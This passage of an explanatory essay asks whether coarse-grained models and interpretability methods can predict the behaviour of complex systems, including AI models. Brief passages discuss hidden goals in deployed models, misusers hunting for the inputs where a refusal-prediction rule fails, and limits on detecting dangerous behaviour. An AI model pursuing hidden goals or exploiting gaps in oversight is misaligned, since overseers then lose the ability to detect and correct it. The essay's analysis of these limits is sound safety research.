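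Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 automata, though many of these were as complicated as the originals. The 16 failures included rule 30, whose output looks random, but also four automata whose long-run behaviour is simple. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether a larger search would have found coarse rules for these 16.

Rule 110 is a more important test than rule 146, which nobody has proved irreducible, but the result for rule 110 is weak. Under rule 110, no row of cells ever turns into one that contains 01010. If a modeller writes 1 for a block of 01010 and 0 for every other block, all the blocks are 0 after the first step and stay that way. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this law trivial. Their other reductions of rule 110 saved little. With blocks of six cells, they could reduce the 64 possible patterns only to 63 symbols. *Prediction* (2010) therefore overstates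 the result in reporting that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" when coarse-grained.

However, they also describe an artificial automaton in which each cell contains a letter, which follows rule 110, and a digit, which follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible because the letters are, but the digits are predictable. An irreducible system can therefore still have a useful law at some level. The example doesn't show how often natural systems have such laws, or whether the laws concern anything people want to know.

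According to *The limited upside of interpretability*, coarse models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but these predictions are likely to be limited in scope. A reader replied that a limited prediction may be enough. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, a chess program, without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, someone might predict whether a more capable AI will try to harm people without knowing what it will do at each step. Nobody has shown that a rough understanding of the AI would be enough to predict this.

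### Terabytes and paragraphs

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that people are unlikely to be able to reduce a modern model's behaviour to a paragraph because the model is so large. Its weights, the numbers it learns in training, fill terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of a terabyte. If people could do it, the essay suggests, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

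Counting the possible files supports part of this argument. A kilobyte contains 8,000 bits, so it can distinguish at most 2^8,000 different files. A terabyte contains 8 trillion bits, so almost no terabyte file can be reconstructed from a one-kilobyte description. But a law doesn't have to reconstruct the system. Recording the position and velocity of every molecule in the one-litre bottle of air, at four bytes per number, would take about 600 billion terabytes, yet the law that connects the air's pressure with its temperature fits on one line. A description can also be true of a system without being able to do the system's job, as the prediction "AlphaZero will win" can be true even though it can't play chess.

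The essay criticizes attempts to explain AI models upwards from individual neurons and circuits, but does not deny that large systems have simpler laws. It notes that meteorologists don't trace individual molecules and recommends the same top-down approach for AI models. Its preferred method, representation engineering, involves looking for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them.

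Its argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity handles inputs for which no simple rule gives the right result, and a short description is likely to leave those inputs out. The peculiarities of single molecules in a gas average out, but those of a network can matter individually. Suppose a short rule predicts with 99.9 per cent accuracy whether a model will refuse a request. If the model receives 10 million requests a day, the rule is wrong about 10,000 of them, and someone who wants to misuse the model will search for those.

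The essay also judges interpretability by its record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that performed one task, and the explanation held less well when they slightly changed the task's format. In May 2025, the essay called the returns from such work "roughly nonexistent". Anthropic's English descriptions of hidden states later helped researchers trace a model's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. This success doesn't answer the argument about rare cases, because the researchers were explaining a fault they had already noticed.

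### When details stop mattering

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice give a more hopeful view in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). They ask why a model that gets nearly every detail wrong can still explain what a real system does. In one of their examples, imaginary particles hop between points on a grid and, at large scales, flow like a real fluid. They argue that the explanation comes from showing that the omitted details make no difference, as physicists do for magnets with the renormalization group.

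Another of their examples is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species produce equal numbers of males and females. Suppose 100 males and 200 females have 300 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average three offspring and females one and a half. Parents who produce extra sons therefore have more grandchildren, and a tendency to produce sons spreads until the numbers are equal. The argument works for many species, however different their bodies and habits, provided that sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

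Marc Lange replied in 2015 that Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming the view it opposes, that a model explains a system because the two share relevant features. Fisher's argument does depend on such a feature, since every animal in it has one father and one mother. The practical requirement for a modeller is similar on either view, because someone has to show which details make no difference. According to *The limited upside of interpretability*, predictions as exact as Fisher's are extremely rare in biology.

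Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to show the same for neural networks. They propose tools that sort a network's features from coarse to fine and put an upper limit on the effect of the fine ones. They want to guarantee that, given the coarse description, changing only the discarded features cannot alter a chosen measure of behaviour by more than a stated amount. They call this separation of scales.

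Such a guarantee is hard to obtain because many small effects can add up. Suppose a network has a million fine features, each equal to +1 or −1, and each adds a hundredth of its value to the output. Their total effect is typically about 10 if their signs are independent, because they mostly cancel, but it is 10,000 if they all have the same sign. A test on ordinary inputs would find only the smaller effect, while a worst-case guarantee has to cover the larger one or rule it out. Greenspan and colleagues think a probabilistic limit is reasonably achievable and regard a strict one as the ideal.

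They also have to decide which details count as "fine". Physicists can order details by distance or energy, but a network has no equally obvious scale. In a language model, one candidate is the length of text over which a feature stays the same, since a topic usually lasts longer than a point of grammar. Another is the level of detail in a sparse autoencoder, where one feature for scientists may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing as the autoencoder grows. If a network has one natural scale, Greenspan and colleagues expect it to combine several of these. Variance alone would be a poor choice, because networks can depend on features that vary little.

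So far this is a research plan. Theorists can completely describe some idealised networks, such as certain infinitely wide ones, but nobody has produced the proposed guarantee for a large language model. Greenspan and colleagues leave two main tasks for future work: building a toy model in which the correct hierarchy of features is known, and building a general tool for real networks. They expect scales to separate in toy models and under restricted conditions, but accept that the separation may weaken in realistic settings. They also warn that some quantities, which physicists call dangerously irrelevant, shrink with each step of coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. A tool that discarded everything that shrank would miss them.

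### Models as tools

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the ecologist Richard Levins argued that a modeller cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once. A fisheries biologist can forecast one population accurately with measurements that apply nowhere else. A physicist's equations for predators and prey give exact results for any pair of species, but leave out most of what real animals do. Levins preferred to give up precision and ask only whether a quantity would rise or fall.

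Since every such model contains false assumptions, he advised building several with different simplifications and trusting the conclusions they share. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not evidence of truth unless there is reason to think that one of them is true. In the rabies models, for example, a modeller could vary the foxes' birth rate and movements in many ways, but if every version allowed a billionth of a fox to survive, their agreement about a second wave would not be evidence that one would occur.

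The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta takes a related view of neuroscience in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). Neuroscientists have to simplify the brain to study it, for example by treating it as a computer. She argues that the success of these models does not show that the brain itself is that simple. She compares scientific knowledge to touch rather than sight, because what researchers learn depends on how they handle their subject and what they want to do with it.

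*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) accepts something similar for neural networks. It cites Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision, and adds that how to measure precision is also a choice. Steering a model roughly requires less detail than guaranteeing its safety.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has put this attitude into practice. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Later that year it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recommends starting from a specific problem, trying simple methods first, and measuring progress on tasks with checkable results. A complete account of the network was no longer the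 team's main goal.

This approach works best when researchers can check the answer. They can measure how well a method detects harmful requests because people can label the requests, but they have no labels for a hidden goal in a deployed model. They can plant a goal in a test model and see whether the method finds it, but the result applies to deployed models only if goals that arise in other ways leave similar traces.

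A model's purpose determines which quantities it should predict, but the other quantities it has to include depend on the system. For example, a wildlife manager who cares only about the total number of animals in two patches still can't forecast that total from the mean alone.

### When more detail gives a vaguer answer

Adding detail to a description that leaves out too much often makes its forecasts less definite. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates*, which considers models with no data to check their output, such as forecasts of a new epidemic. Each added process brings parameters that somebody has to measure or guess. Uncertainty in these parameters passes into the result, and it grows further when the effect of one parameter depends on the value of another.

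A model that multiplies independent factors is a simple case. Suppose each factor has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5:

| Factors | Standard deviation of the result | Share of variance from factors acting separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 79% |

The rest of the variance comes from interactions. For example, if two factors are each 50 per cent too high, their product is 125 per cent too high, although the separate errors add up to only 100 per cent.

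Puy and colleagues measure this with two effective dimensions of a model. The first is the number of parameters that noticeably affect the result. The second is the largest number of parameters whose joint effects are needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance. In the table, this second number is one, two and three. Across more than two million artificial models, they found that uncertainty tended to rise with both dimensions. They also compared three models of COVID-19 immunity. Adding vaccination to the simplest model barely changed the uncertainty of its forecasts, but adding different vaccination strategies made later forecasts much more uncertain.

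Adding detail does not always make a model's output more uncertain. If a modeller replaces one estimated total with the sum of ten equal parts, each with the same percentage uncertainty as the original estimate, independent errors partly cancel and the uncertainty of the total falls by about two thirds. Detail increases uncertainty most when the new parameters interact strongly with the old ones.

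A vaguer forecast may also reflect the real uncertainty more accurately. For example, the herd immunity threshold for a uniform population looks exact only because the model assumes that susceptibility does not vary. Puy and colleagues recognise this, and advise modellers to match the level of detail to their purpose and the quality of their data.

Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether extra detail has made a model less accurate. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers cite Google Flu Trends, which used 50 million search queries to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors about flu. Its engineers made it more complicated after it missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, but between 2011 and 2013 it still overestimated visits, sometimes by more than 50 per cent. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made better estimates using only the previous week's visits.

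### Explanations inside the network

Interpretability researchers avoid one of these difficulties, estimating parameters, because they know every weight in a network exactly. They can also repeat any experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that succeeds on inputs it has never seen must have learned some regularity in its training data. A regularity makes data compressible, just as an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's swings. They conclude that the steps by which the network uses what it has learned are an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract.

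This gives them a standard for judging explanations. An explanation is faithful if the intermediate values it predicts closely match the network's own at each layer, and matching the final output is not enough. However, an exact copy of the network would meet this standard without helping anyone understand it, so a good explanation must also be short enough for a person to follow.

The argument from compression does not show that such an explanation exists. Even if training compresses a vast amount of text into a terabyte of weights, those weights may be impossible to reduce to a page. The argument also does not show that people could understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this problem and discuss "alien concepts", which a network uses but nobody could translate into human terms. They think interpretability may be fundamentally flawed if a model relies mostly on such concepts.

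Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite possibility the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that people could in principle understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, given enough time and good tools. The weak form is that they could understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider at least the weak form necessary for the field to succeed, but they offer no argument that either is true and have not yet defined the class of systems. Even if the weak form were true, the problem of rare cases would remain, because the model behaviour that people did not understand might include the dangerous behaviour.
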